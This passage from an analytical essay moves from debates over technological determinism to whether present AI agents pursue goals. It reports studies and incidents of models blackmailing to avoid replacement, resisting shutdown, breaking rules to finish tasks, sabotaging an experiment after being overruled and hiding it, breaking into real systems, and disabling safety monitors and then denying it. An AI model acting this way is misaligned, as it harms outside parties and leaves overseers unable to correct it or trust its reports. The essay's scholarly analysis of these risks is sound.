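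Ellul might not have seen this case as an objection, since turning a machinist's knowledge into explicit instructions is just what he meant by technique. But it seems to conflict with his claim that people adopt whichever method gives the best measured results, because managers and generals backed numerical control years before it could cover its costs in an ordinary factory.

### Missile guidance

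Nuclear missiles seem a much harder case for Ellul's critics. Each generation was more accurate than the last, as if accuracy improved by itself. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie set out to show that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable.

A warhead aimed at a city can miss by a kilometre and still destroy it, but one aimed at a concrete missile silo has to land very close. According to physicists' discussion of the book in APS's *Reviews* (1994), the US Air Force wanted to hit military targets and was very interested in accuracy. The Navy saw its submarine missiles as a threat against cities and actively opposed making them more accurate. Their guidance improved anyway because their range was increasing. The same angular error produces a bigger miss over a longer distance, so engineers needed better guidance just to keep the miss from growing.

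The technology also had several possible paths. Inertial guidance, which came to dominate, uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track the missile's movement without any outside signal. It competed with guidance by radio, by the stars and by satellite, and engineers also disagreed about how to build the gyroscopes. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT kept offering the Air Force more accurate instruments, and had a system for the MX missile before anyone had chosen the missile for development. In a passage quoted in Beauman (2020), MacKenzie compares all this to office politics, which outsiders find "intricate, devious, and boring", so they tell a simpler story about technology instead.

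Draper's laboratory made ever better instruments, and its customers then found missions for them, which looks a lot like Winner's reverse adaptation. MacKenzie's evidence therefore counts against the idea of a natural path towards accuracy, but it supports much of what Winner said about large organisations.

### Seven objections

Seven objections to the older theories come from these cases and from the work of MacKenzie and Wajcman, the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, and the STS scholar Sally Wyatt.

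1. Technology has no will. If someone writes that technology demanded faster transport, this must be shorthand for what some people did. Smith and Marx, who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* together, called determinism "hard" when it credits technology itself with the power to bring about change, and "soft" when technology is one cause among several. The objection defeats the hard version. It does little damage to Winner, who said plainly that the people in his systems think and act, and it mainly requires Ellul to rewrite his sentences as claims about people.

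2. People with interests stand behind the machine. At General Electric they were managers who had just lost a strike, and Noble thinks that talk of technical necessity hid them from view. Winner could answer that anyone else in charge would have done the same. To refute that, a historian needs to find people in a similar position who wanted something different. MacKenzie did so, since the Navy and the Air Force both had nuclear missiles and disagreed about how accurate they should be.

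3. Users decide what an artefact is. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch later found a good example on American farms, where owners of early Ford cars jacked up a back wheel, attached a belt and used the engine to run washing machines and grind corn. This is awkward for Ellul, who emphasised how people adapt to techniques. But the freedom varies with the technology. A household can plug almost anything into the electricity network, but it can't choose the voltage.

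4. People can resist a technology or withdraw from it. Ellul expected moral objections to have little effect, but in 1978 Austrians voted in a referendum not to open a nuclear power station that was already built, and it never opened. Wyatt studied people who didn't use the internet, and distinguished those who had never wanted it and those who had given it up from those who had never had access and those who had lost it. The first two groups show that adoption isn't a one-way street. The objection is weaker where other people's adoption raises the price of refusing, as when a bank closes its branches because most customers have gone online.

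5. The design could have gone otherwise. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, explain the reasoning: the technical requirements leave room for several designs, so whichever one emerges, a different one was possible. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, adds that the more people adopt a technology, the more money and experience go into improving it, so an early lead can become a permanent one. A technology may then be the best because it won, instead of winning because it was the best. This is a strong argument against Ellul's "one best way", but a weaker one against Heilbroner, whose claim was about sequence. The safety bicycle could have looked quite different, but nobody could have built it before someone could make a decent chain. It is also easier to imagine an alternative than to show that it would have worked.

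6. Effects depend on adoption and institutions. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares American industries according to how exposed they were to computerised numerical control between 1970 and 2010. The more exposed industries raised their productivity and cut production jobs, but union members were shielded from the losses. So the same machines had different effects on people with different protection. Unlike most of the others, this objection is aimed at determinism. It leaves open whether anyone could have stopped the machines from coming.

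7. Talk of inevitability serves those who profit from it, and can make itself true. Noble calls determinism a "legitimating prop for capitalism", and Wyatt notes that employers use it to justify cutting jobs. MacKenzie's example of a prediction that makes itself true is Moore's Law, originally the forecast that the number of components on the most advanced microchips would double every year. Chipmakers believed it and planned their research and factories to keep up, which helped the number to keep doubling. But belief is not enough. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to go on getting faster, and they didn't.

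The last objection is awkward for the critics, because if everyone in an industry acts on the same forecast, a single firm will not change the result by abandoning it. From inside that firm, the technology will seem to be developing by itself. MacKenzie has explained how this happens, which Ellul did not, but the explanation does not make the firm any freer.

### Technological momentum

Several of these objections apply much better to a bicycle in 1880 than to an electricity network a century later. The American historian Thomas Hughes explained this with what he called *technological momentum*. He thought that society does most of the shaping while a technological system is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it matures.

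His main evidence was the history of electricity. Before the First World War, Chicago, Berlin and London all had access to much the same equipment, but politics led them to build very different networks. In Chicago, one company supplied most of the city from a few large stations. London had dozens of small suppliers using different voltages and frequencies, because its local authorities guarded their independence. This comes close to a test of Winner's theory, because it compares places with the same technology but different people in charge. For young systems, the result is evidence against the theory.

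As a system grows, it accumulates single-purpose machinery, engineers trained in one specialty, debts, suppliers and favourable laws, all of which are hard to redirect. Hughes described this in a study of the German chemical industry. During the First World War the firm BASF became expert at making ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives, by combining hydrogen with nitrogen at high pressure. After the war its plants and specialists did not have enough to do, so, like NASA after the Moon landings, it looked for a task to fit them. It applied the same methods to making wood alcohol and then petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, but BASF had by then become part of the chemical giant IG Farben, which had invested too much to give up easily. In 1933 IG Farben signed a contract under which Hitler's government guaranteed the price of the petrol.

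Momentum differs from autonomy because it has a history and can end. Hughes pointed to American car manufacturing, one of the largest systems in the world, which changed direction in the 1970s under the combined pressure of expensive oil, new laws and foreign competition. The idea could become circular if the only evidence that a system has momentum is that it keeps going. Hughes largely avoids this by using evidence a historian can count beforehand, such as capital and specialists.

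If Hughes is right, people who want to influence a technology should act early. But the British scholar David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that nobody knows what a technology's effects will be while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are known, changing it has become expensive. Winner's account of drift describes the same problem.

### Do hotel keys act?

Hughes still wrote about technology and society as two things that influence each other. In the 1980s Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed *actor-network theory*, which rejects that division. In this theory, an actor is anything that affects what others do, whether a person, an animal or an object.

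Latour's best-known example is a hotel manager who wants guests to leave their room keys at the desk. A few do when he asks politely, and a few more do when he puts up a sign. Then he attaches a heavy metal weight to each key, and nearly everyone hands it in because nobody wants to carry it around. The weight now does a job that the manager used to do with words, and an account that mentioned only people would leave out what changed the guests' behaviour. Callon studied an attempt to save the scallops in a French bay, in which researchers needed the larvae to attach to collectors. He described this as a negotiation with the scallops, which broke down when later larvae failed to attach.

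This idea is useful against both sides of the older debate. It accounts for the effects of objects themselves, which an explanation based on competing interests can easily miss, without suggesting that technology as a whole is moving in a particular direction. But having such effects doesn't make an object a goal-directed system. If a guest unscrews the weight and leaves it in the room, the manager has to find another solution, because the weight can't adapt. The larvae were not trying to defeat the researchers either. Omohundro's chess robot and its plug would both be actors in Latour's sense, but only the robot pursues a goal. Actor-network theorists deliberately use the same words for people and things, so anyone who needs this distinction has to get it from elsewhere.

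### Winner's reply and the answer to it

Pinch and Bijker called their approach *social constructivism*. Its supporters often said they were opening the "black box" of technology, meaning that they looked inside machines that other scholars took for granted. Winner answered them in 1993 with *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, which AcaWiki summarises and STS Infrastructures quotes. He praised their careful research but complained of an "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He said they explained why one design beat another but seldom asked how the winning design affected communities, daily life or the distribution of power. The bicycle study is open to this complaint because it treats women as a market that influenced the design, and says little about what the safety bicycle did for them once they could ride it.

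The complaint is less fair to MacKenzie and Wajcman, who had said that effects were a valid subject, and it hardly applies to Noble, who was concerned almost entirely with effects. Scholars can also explain where a machine came from and still study its effects.

Winner's complaint about excluded groups is more serious. A researcher who studies the groups that took part in a dispute may miss people whom nobody consulted. In Noble's own evidence, for example, Holmes recalled that he and his colleagues never told the union about record-playback, and that the machinists had little opportunity to react. The machinists would have had more at stake than almost anyone, but a history based on who argued with whom in the laboratory would have left them out. Pinch and Bijker did include people who threw stones at bicycles, so their method can find outsiders whose actions left a record. *The Social Construction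 of Mountain Bikes*, a later study by a sympathetic critic, also questions the idea of relevant groups and whether the approach deals adequately with conflict between them.

Winner also objected that constructivists would not say whether a technology was good or bad. They had borrowed this neutrality from the sociology of science, where researchers study how scientists came to accept a theory without asking whether it is true. Winner thought that neutrality about technology amounted to accepting the status quo. He was partly defending his own work. In a famous 1980 essay, he had claimed that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the parkways of Long Island to keep out buses, and with them poor and black visitors. The sociologist Steve Woolgar had objected to giving this political reading priority over others.

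Mark Elam replied for the constructivists in the same journal in 1994. His title, *Anti Anticonstructivism*, echoed an essay in which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had attacked the fear of relativism without defending relativism. Elam likewise aimed to calm Winner's fears by arguing that people who doubt there is a final standpoint for judging technology can still care about what it does. Bijker had already taken a similar position among constructivists in *Do not despair* (1990). He refused to stay silent on practical questions, and joked that colleagues who would not take part in decisions should serve as court jesters. He expected to find the answers case by case.

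This answers the charge of indifference better than the charge of neglect. A constructivist can condemn a machine, as Noble did, but the method doesn't determine who counts as harmed. Case studies also don't answer Winner's older worry about drift, because a hundred histories of individual machines, each full of choices, may not show that anyone chose the machines' combined effect.

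## Do present AI systems pursue goals in the way the argument needs?

The lathes and gyroscopes that Noble and MacKenzie wrote about didn't raise the question of whether a machine pursues goals, but recent AI systems do. Most of these systems use a *large language model*, a program that learns from an enormous number of examples to continue a text and is then trained further to follow instructions. Companies increasingly run these models as *agents*, giving them tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and letting them take many steps without asking anyone. Unlike a lathe, an agent can look for another route when one is closed. But this ability isn't enough for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which applies most clearly to a machine with a lasting, open-ended goal.

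### What would count as evidence of a goal

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a meeting room, and the booking page is down. If the agent emails the reception desk instead, it has persisted after its first method failed. That is only weak evidence of a goal, since a fly also persists when it keeps flying into a closed window. The evidence is stronger if the agent adapts its methods to the circumstances, so that it emails reception only when the page fails and stops once the organiser cancels the meeting.

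All this could still be true of an agent that books rooms only because someone asked. To show that an agent had an aim of its own, a researcher would have to find it pursuing the same thing in many unrelated settings. A good candidate would be an agent that looked for extra computer access whether it was booking rooms, checking invoices or writing a poem.

A goal given in a model's instructions usually ends with the task, and the user can replace it by typing another sentence. If a model acquired a goal in training, it would bring that goal to every task, and its users might not know. Either kind of goal can give an agent instrumental reasons, since even an agent with an assigned task will do better if nobody interrupts it. But Omohundro's chess robot keeps its goal permanently and resists anyone who tries to change it, whereas an agent that switches tasks when told to is treating each task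 as a way of following instructions.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several companies as assistants in fictional firms. In one run, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that the firm would shut it down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 per cent of scenarios, mostly when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Other companies' models behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

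This looks like survival, the first item on Bostrom's list. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A test of persistence has to block some routes to the goal, but if it leaves only one, and emails about an affair make that one conspicuous, it can't show whether the model would have chosen blackmail when it had an alternative.

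According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, and says its newer models no longer behave this way. If so, Claude may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, without working out that a machine can't achieve its goals once it is off. A learned script can do as much harm as a calculated plan, but the two predict different behaviour. A model following a script should protect itself when its situation resembles the story, while a model planning towards a goal should do so even in situations that no story has covered, and should stop when survival no longer helps it reach that goal.

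### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, compare this research with attempts to teach language to apes. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

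They find similar weaknesses in the study of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. In one often-repeated anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a human worker online and falsely claimed to be blind, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing. Other studies lack a control condition, or describe a model's output with words like "pretending" that presuppose a mind with intentions.

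Their criticism is strongest where a test contains conflicting orders. In one set of experiments, researchers told models to work through a series of maths problems, then partway through told them to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarises a later analysis that attributed much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to their wording.

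Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to crime. This is a good reason not to infer a model's character from its behavior in one scenario. But an agent with access to a real bank account can spend real money while it plays a part, so the comparison is less reassuring about the consequences. The researchers don't dismiss the risk, and they mainly ask for better experiments.

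Researchers have since tried several approaches. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies by having a model decide whether to replace one piece of software with another, then swapping the model's own role in the scenario. If the merits are the same but the verdict changes with the role, unclear instructions are an unlikely explanation. But a model could also learn such a bias from stories about machines that want to live. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a small model that chooses between "keep" and "stop", also cautions that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate that the model has survival as an objective.

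### When the honest route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* comes closest to testing what a planner would do. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven office-like computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine is due to shut down. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or keeping a computer running past its scheduled shutdown. The shortcut was against the rules in most versions, and the prompt never mentioned it. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

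The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. In the basic version they did so in only 4 of 210 runs. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Change to the task | Effect on use of the shortcut, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt says that success is critical | 0.0 |
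| The prompt adds existential language as well | −0.5, compared with critical stakes alone |
| The shortcut is permitted but useless | −7.6, compared with permitted and useful |

These results are hard to explain by role-play alone. If the models were acting out stories about desperate machines, more dramatic language should have produced more rule-breaking, and it didn't. The shortcut's usefulness did make a difference, even when the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions. In most of the cases the researchers examined closely, the model had tried the approved procedure first. The models persisted at the task and chose their methods according to the circumstances.

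Taking the shortcut was also uncommon. Even with the approved procedure closed, the models did so in only 37 of 210 runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it in any version. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for two thirds of all cases. When one task became impossible within the rules, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a simple reminder of the policy cut the number of violations from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

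In every run, the models' aim was to complete the assigned task. They kept a computer running because the analysis was unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models planned strategically against users, and they note that a model's sensitivity to usefulness within one task doesn't show that models with different final goals would converge on the same means. The tasks were also short and had no lasting consequences, so a model had little to gain by accumulating power for later.

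### Goals that come from training

Reinforcement learning seems to be the stage of training most likely to produce a goal nobody assigned, since it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In 2025 researchers designed 76 tasks, called InstrumentalEval, to find out whether models trained this way pursue instrumental goals more often. The tasks cover behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and pretending to be aligned. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the tasks to 16 successive versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

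The rate was 25 per cent after the model had learned to imitate good answers, and 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and coding. The rate rose to 46 per cent early in that stage and fell to 12 per cent by the end. If reinforcement learning steadily strengthened a tendency to seek power, the rate should have kept rising.

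The peak is less certain than the final decline. A second language model judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, but on 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens (fragments of words). Models often write longer answers as this kind of training continues, so some of the decline may come from answers that were cut short. InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes about a scenario, and Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score does not establish that the model has an internal goal.

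Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training exercises in which a model could earn the reward without doing the task, a failure called *reward hacking*. The model developed a strong drive for high scores, which it pursued in very different simulations. It attacked other computer systems in some, tampered with its own reward in another, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released behaved nearly as badly.

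This experiment meets the requirement that a system pursue the same aim across settings better than anything else so far. It shows that developers can create a persistent, unwanted aim by rewarding the wrong behaviour, and Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove from its ordinary training contributed to real incidents. But the experimenters deliberately chose the bad exercises, and another language model simulated the results of every action. The danger was real, since Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises in its normal training mix for various faults that spring, but most of the mix was sound.

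Even a persistent drive for scores can have two explanations. OpenAI, discussing what it calls reward-seeking, notes that a model may value a grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. During training the two would look alike. The model would behave differently only when approval and the other objective required different actions, and the experiment with the 80 exercises was not designed to test such a case.

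*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, reports cases of models acting for a cause that their instructions opposed. In one scenario, human colleagues at an AI laboratory have overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered covertly in a combined 200 runs, and the remaining model did so once. Open interference was more common, and one version of Claude interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs.

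The agent acted for a cause unrelated to its own power, and the scenario had already given it a history of objections to continue. Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in 12 of its 20 runs said that it might be in a test. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, models given the same history behaved very differently from one another, so the scenario can't fully explain their behavior. Some of the difference probably comes from training.

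### Agents on the real internet

Incidents outside the laboratory have no control conditions, but nobody designed them to produce a striking result. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of four such incidents, the only ones of that severity it found in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

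In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email account to continue its exercise, and a phone number to register one. It looked for money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service, and it then published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The model sought resources as an instrumental goal without anyone suggesting it. But it sought money for a particular purchase and moved on once it had a free alternative, whereas a general drive for resources would have given it a reason to keep looking.

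Another of the models tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. The chess robot would have tried to continue its task.

Anthropic at first said the incidents happened because the models believed the internet was a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It then replayed the transcripts from various points with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned that reading human intentions into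 a machine can make it look more sinister than it is, but here the mistake was to accept a machine's stated beliefs, which made it look more innocent.

Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, and says it found no goals beyond the assigned one. Anthropic has an interest in reaching this conclusion about its own product. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

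Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had switched on internet access deliberately, so the configuration mistake can't explain this incident.

These were all exercises in attacking computers, which reward a model for getting around obstacles. Later cases came from more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. The effects were minimal in the cases found so far. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", because the model kept going when it could not finish the task as given.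 The company thinks clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of it, but adds that users give agents unclear tasks every day.

Some unintended AI behavior has no obvious connection with power or survival. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a police department that it might have information about a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank. It is hard to think of a goal this would have served other than getting the form submitted.

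OpenAI's disclosures of the same month are more worrying in one respect. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, and that one of them then denied it. OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Researchers could test this by giving agents many unrelated jobs where the monitor does not hinder the work. If the agents still interfered with it, the assigned task could not be the reason. OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, but these too might be side effects of finishing a job.

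Such behaviour is rare as a share of everything agents do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic's published report on the model), reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of responses and that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. A rate just under that limit would still mean almost a thousand cases in ten million responses. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and showed some deception. Tests before release are not a reliable guarantee either, since Anthropic says it got no warning about Mythos 5 from its own.

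### How long an assigned goal lasts

Some present agents break restrictions in pursuit of an assigned task and choose their methods by what works. No experiment or incident described here shows a model that has a stable final goal of its own or seeks power in general. The model deliberately trained to seek high scores comes closest to having a stable final goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the empirical argument that AI systems will be catastrophically hard to switch off needs substantially more evidence.

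The evidence also gives little support to the more optimistic view that a model that understands morality will act on it. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 joined in price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical. This is a reason to give little weight to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o about curing cancer.

An agent may not need a final goal of its own to behave like the chess robot for a while. If a user tells it to earn as much money as possible over the next year, that instruction gives it an open-ended goal, and more time and resources would help it throughout the year. Whether it resisted a shutdown partway through would depend on how much weight it gave to its operators' wishes compared with the task. Mythos 5 gave them too little weight in its security exercise, but none of the runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved more than about 34 hours of work. Tests that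 use short tasks with a definite end can't show how such an agent would behave over a year.

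## Which of the objections fail against a system that pursues goals?

Historians and STS researchers developed their objections by studying bicycles, lathes and power networks, none of which chose its own actions. Four of the objections depend on this more than they seem to: that technology has no will, that people are behind what a machine does, that users decide what a technology is, and that people can resist it. Each is weaker against a machine that chooses its actions by their expected results, but each still holds in some circumstances.

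### Technology has no will

In a 2023 commentary, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the habit of treating AI as a single thing with powers. The term covers many different techniques, products and research projects. She argued that even controversy over what AI will do strengthens the impression that AI is one thing that can act, and that this impression helps to attract investment. She is right about much of the public debate. "AI will want to survive" is as empty as "technology demanded faster transport" unless the speaker names a system, its goal and its means of pursuing that goal.

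Suchman also makes a more general objection in *Agencies in Technology Design*, arguing that no person or machine has the ability to act alone, because that ability depends on an arrangement of people and things. One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia. As a patient goes under, the work of keeping the body alive passes in stages to anaesthetists, machines and routines, and it passes back as the patient wakes. An AI agent similarly depends on other people's work. It can send an email or spend money only because people maintain the servers, pay the electricity bill and have given it an account. Suchman warns that when such work is overlooked, the humans disappear from view and the machine seems mysterious.

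This doesn't remove the problem that Omohundro described. His chess robot would guard the wall socket precisely because it depends on it. Instrumental convergence applies only if something in the arrangement chooses actions by their expected outcomes, but that thing need not be conscious or have a will. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar definition of agency, under which a system is an agent if it would act differently on learning that its actions had different effects. We could test a simple machine that presses the left of two switches by swapping what the switches do. It passes if it learns of the swap and presses the right one instead, whether or not it feels anything, and fails if it keeps pressing the left one out of habit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to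 losing.

People imagine minds in machines that have none, partly because a personality is easier to understand than an algorithm. That may explain why someone thinks a chatbot is lonely, but a chess program wins whether or not anyone imagines it has a mind.

A more serious doubt is whether a system has goals at all. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internal workings. For example, one observer may think a delivery robot's goal is to deliver parcels, while another thinks it is to please customers, and everything the robot has done so far may fit both. If the goal exists only in the observer's description, it seems a poor basis for predicting what the robot will do.

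One answer is to ask only whether it is useful to describe something as pursuing goals, a practical test that corporations often pass. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this idea and argues that such usefulness is good evidence that a system really is an agent.

Instrumental convergence itself suggests another answer. If every plausible description of the robot's goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, we can predict that it will try to stay on without knowing which description is right. The uncertainty matters only where the descriptions lead to different predictions. For example, the robot's goal might be to deliver parcels, or to deliver parcels for as long as its operators want. If the operators have never asked it to stop, we can't tell from its record which goal it has. So the objection still leaves doubt about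 whether a particular system's goal is open-ended, and about how much weight the system gives to human control.

The objection also holds against anyone who ascribes a goal to "AI" in general, and it holds for systems that do not choose actions for their expected outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a language model that has only learned to imitate human text, though the further training developers usually add typically makes such a model goal-directed.

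### Who profits, who answers and who chooses

The idea that people with interests stand behind the machine goes back at least to Marx. In *Capital Volume One*, he calls machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes and says one could write a history of the inventions made for that purpose since 1830. He quotes James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who introduced self-acting machine tools after the engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth said the tools let him cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits. Owners like Nasmyth are the "master" whom Winner finds behind the machinery, even in passages where Marx describes a factory as a monster.

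Some critics of warnings about AI now make a similar argument. Governments pay for AI research and restrict the export of chips, and companies decide what to train and when to release it. On this view, a small number of powerful people already control AI, and talk of runaway machines hides them from the public. Winner sums up the general position as "behind industrialization, the industrialists", but he goes on to question it. He finds that scholars who insist on free choice often also describe modernisation as irresistible, without noticing the conflict.

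Winner also reports that Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse departed from Marx with theories in which the master has become "a redundancy". A ruling class may enjoy its position, but anyone in that position would have to follow the same course. Owners in these theories have little freedom, but they still make the decisions. A goal-directed machine can make its owner redundant more literally, by making the decisions itself.

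One of Winner's own stories helps separate the role of answering for a machine from the role of choosing its moves. In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe went to see the Chess Player, a mechanical figure exhibited by the showman Johann Maelzel. Poe argued that there must be a person inside, because a pure machine would always win and this one sometimes lost. His reasoning was bad, but there was a person inside. Maelzel took the ticket money and was answerable for the deception, while the hidden player chose the moves. A company that sells a chess program today also takes the money and answers the complaints, but the program chooses the moves. Knowing everything about the company's interests would not help an opponent predict the program's next move.

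In Marx's factories these roles were seldom separate. A self-acting spinning machine repeated the movements its builder had given it, so it could do little except help its owner get thread and obedient workers. The owner of an AI agent supplies a goal and some tools, and the agent works out the steps. When Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software during a security exercise, Anthropic had to answer for the damage, but nobody there had chosen to publish it.

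Marx's explanation also leads us to expect that a machine's effects will serve its owner, as Nasmyth's tools did. A misaligned system may not serve anyone. The owner in Wiener's story of the bottle factory went bankrupt, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from breaking into strangers' computers. A critic can still trace such cases to somebody's interests, for example by showing that competition for customers led a company to deploy a system too soon. That may be true and important, but it explains only why the system was running, not what it did next.

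The objection is strongest when the owner wanted the harm or chose not to look. If a company tells its agent to win a contract by any means, and the agent bribes an official, blaming a rogue machine would be absurd. The objection is also right about responsibility. Owners decide whether to deploy an agent, which accounts it can use and how closely to watch it, and a court can hold them responsible for those decisions even if they could not have predicted the harmful step. The law already treats keepers of dangerous animals in much the same way.

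Owners also decide how long a system's choices continue, if they can stop or retrain it. Marx could take this control for granted because spinning machines could not act to keep themselves running.

### The purchasing agent and the ledger

In Pinch and Bijker's account, cyclists helped decide what a bicycle was by seeing different problems in it. Suchman extends the point to technologies that have already left the laboratory. She discusses Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which surgeons work from video screens instead of looking directly into the body. Nurses do much of the work of keeping the cameras, monitors and people coordinated. Aanestad regards this as design work, although few people would call the nurses designers. A language model is even less finished when it reaches its users, since it can translate, tutor or write programs depending on what they type.

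But users can change only so much by seeing a system differently. Imagine that a chain of grocery shops installs an agent that can read the sales and stock records and order stock from suppliers. Its developers have trained it to minimise the combined cost of empty shelves and spoiled food. Nobody explains this to the staff of one shop, who treat the agent as a record-keeper. They use it to look things up, and they enter deliveries a day late because record-keeping doesn't seem urgent.

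When the staff record deliveries late, they change what the agent knows and therefore what it orders, but not what it is trying to minimise. Suppose that one evening the shop has 100 cartons of milk, but 60 of them arrived that morning and are not yet in the records. The agent expects customers to buy 80 before the next delivery. The records show only 40, so it orders 40 more, and the shop is left with 60 cartons it didn't need. If the agent can learn from the spoiled milk, it may discover that this shop's records run late and plan around the staff's habit of treating it as a ledger, by estimating deliveries from the suppliers' invoices.

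Bicycles could not do this. When enough people saw the high-wheeler as dangerous, manufacturers had a reason to build lower bicycles, but the high-wheelers already in people's sheds did not adjust themselves. The shop staff could influence their agent in a similar way, but only through someone who can retrain it, give it new instructions or take away its permission to place orders.

With some systems, that person could be any user. Suppose the shop manager tells the agent to keep records and order nothing. If the agent gives instructions more weight than its task, it will stop ordering and become the record-keeper the staff took it for. Many present AI assistants usually behave this way, so the objection applies to them better than it did to bicycles, which riders couldn't redesign by giving instructions. But if the agent's main goal is to prevent empty shelves and spoiled food, it will treat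 the new instruction as an obstacle, because obeying would leave more shelves empty.

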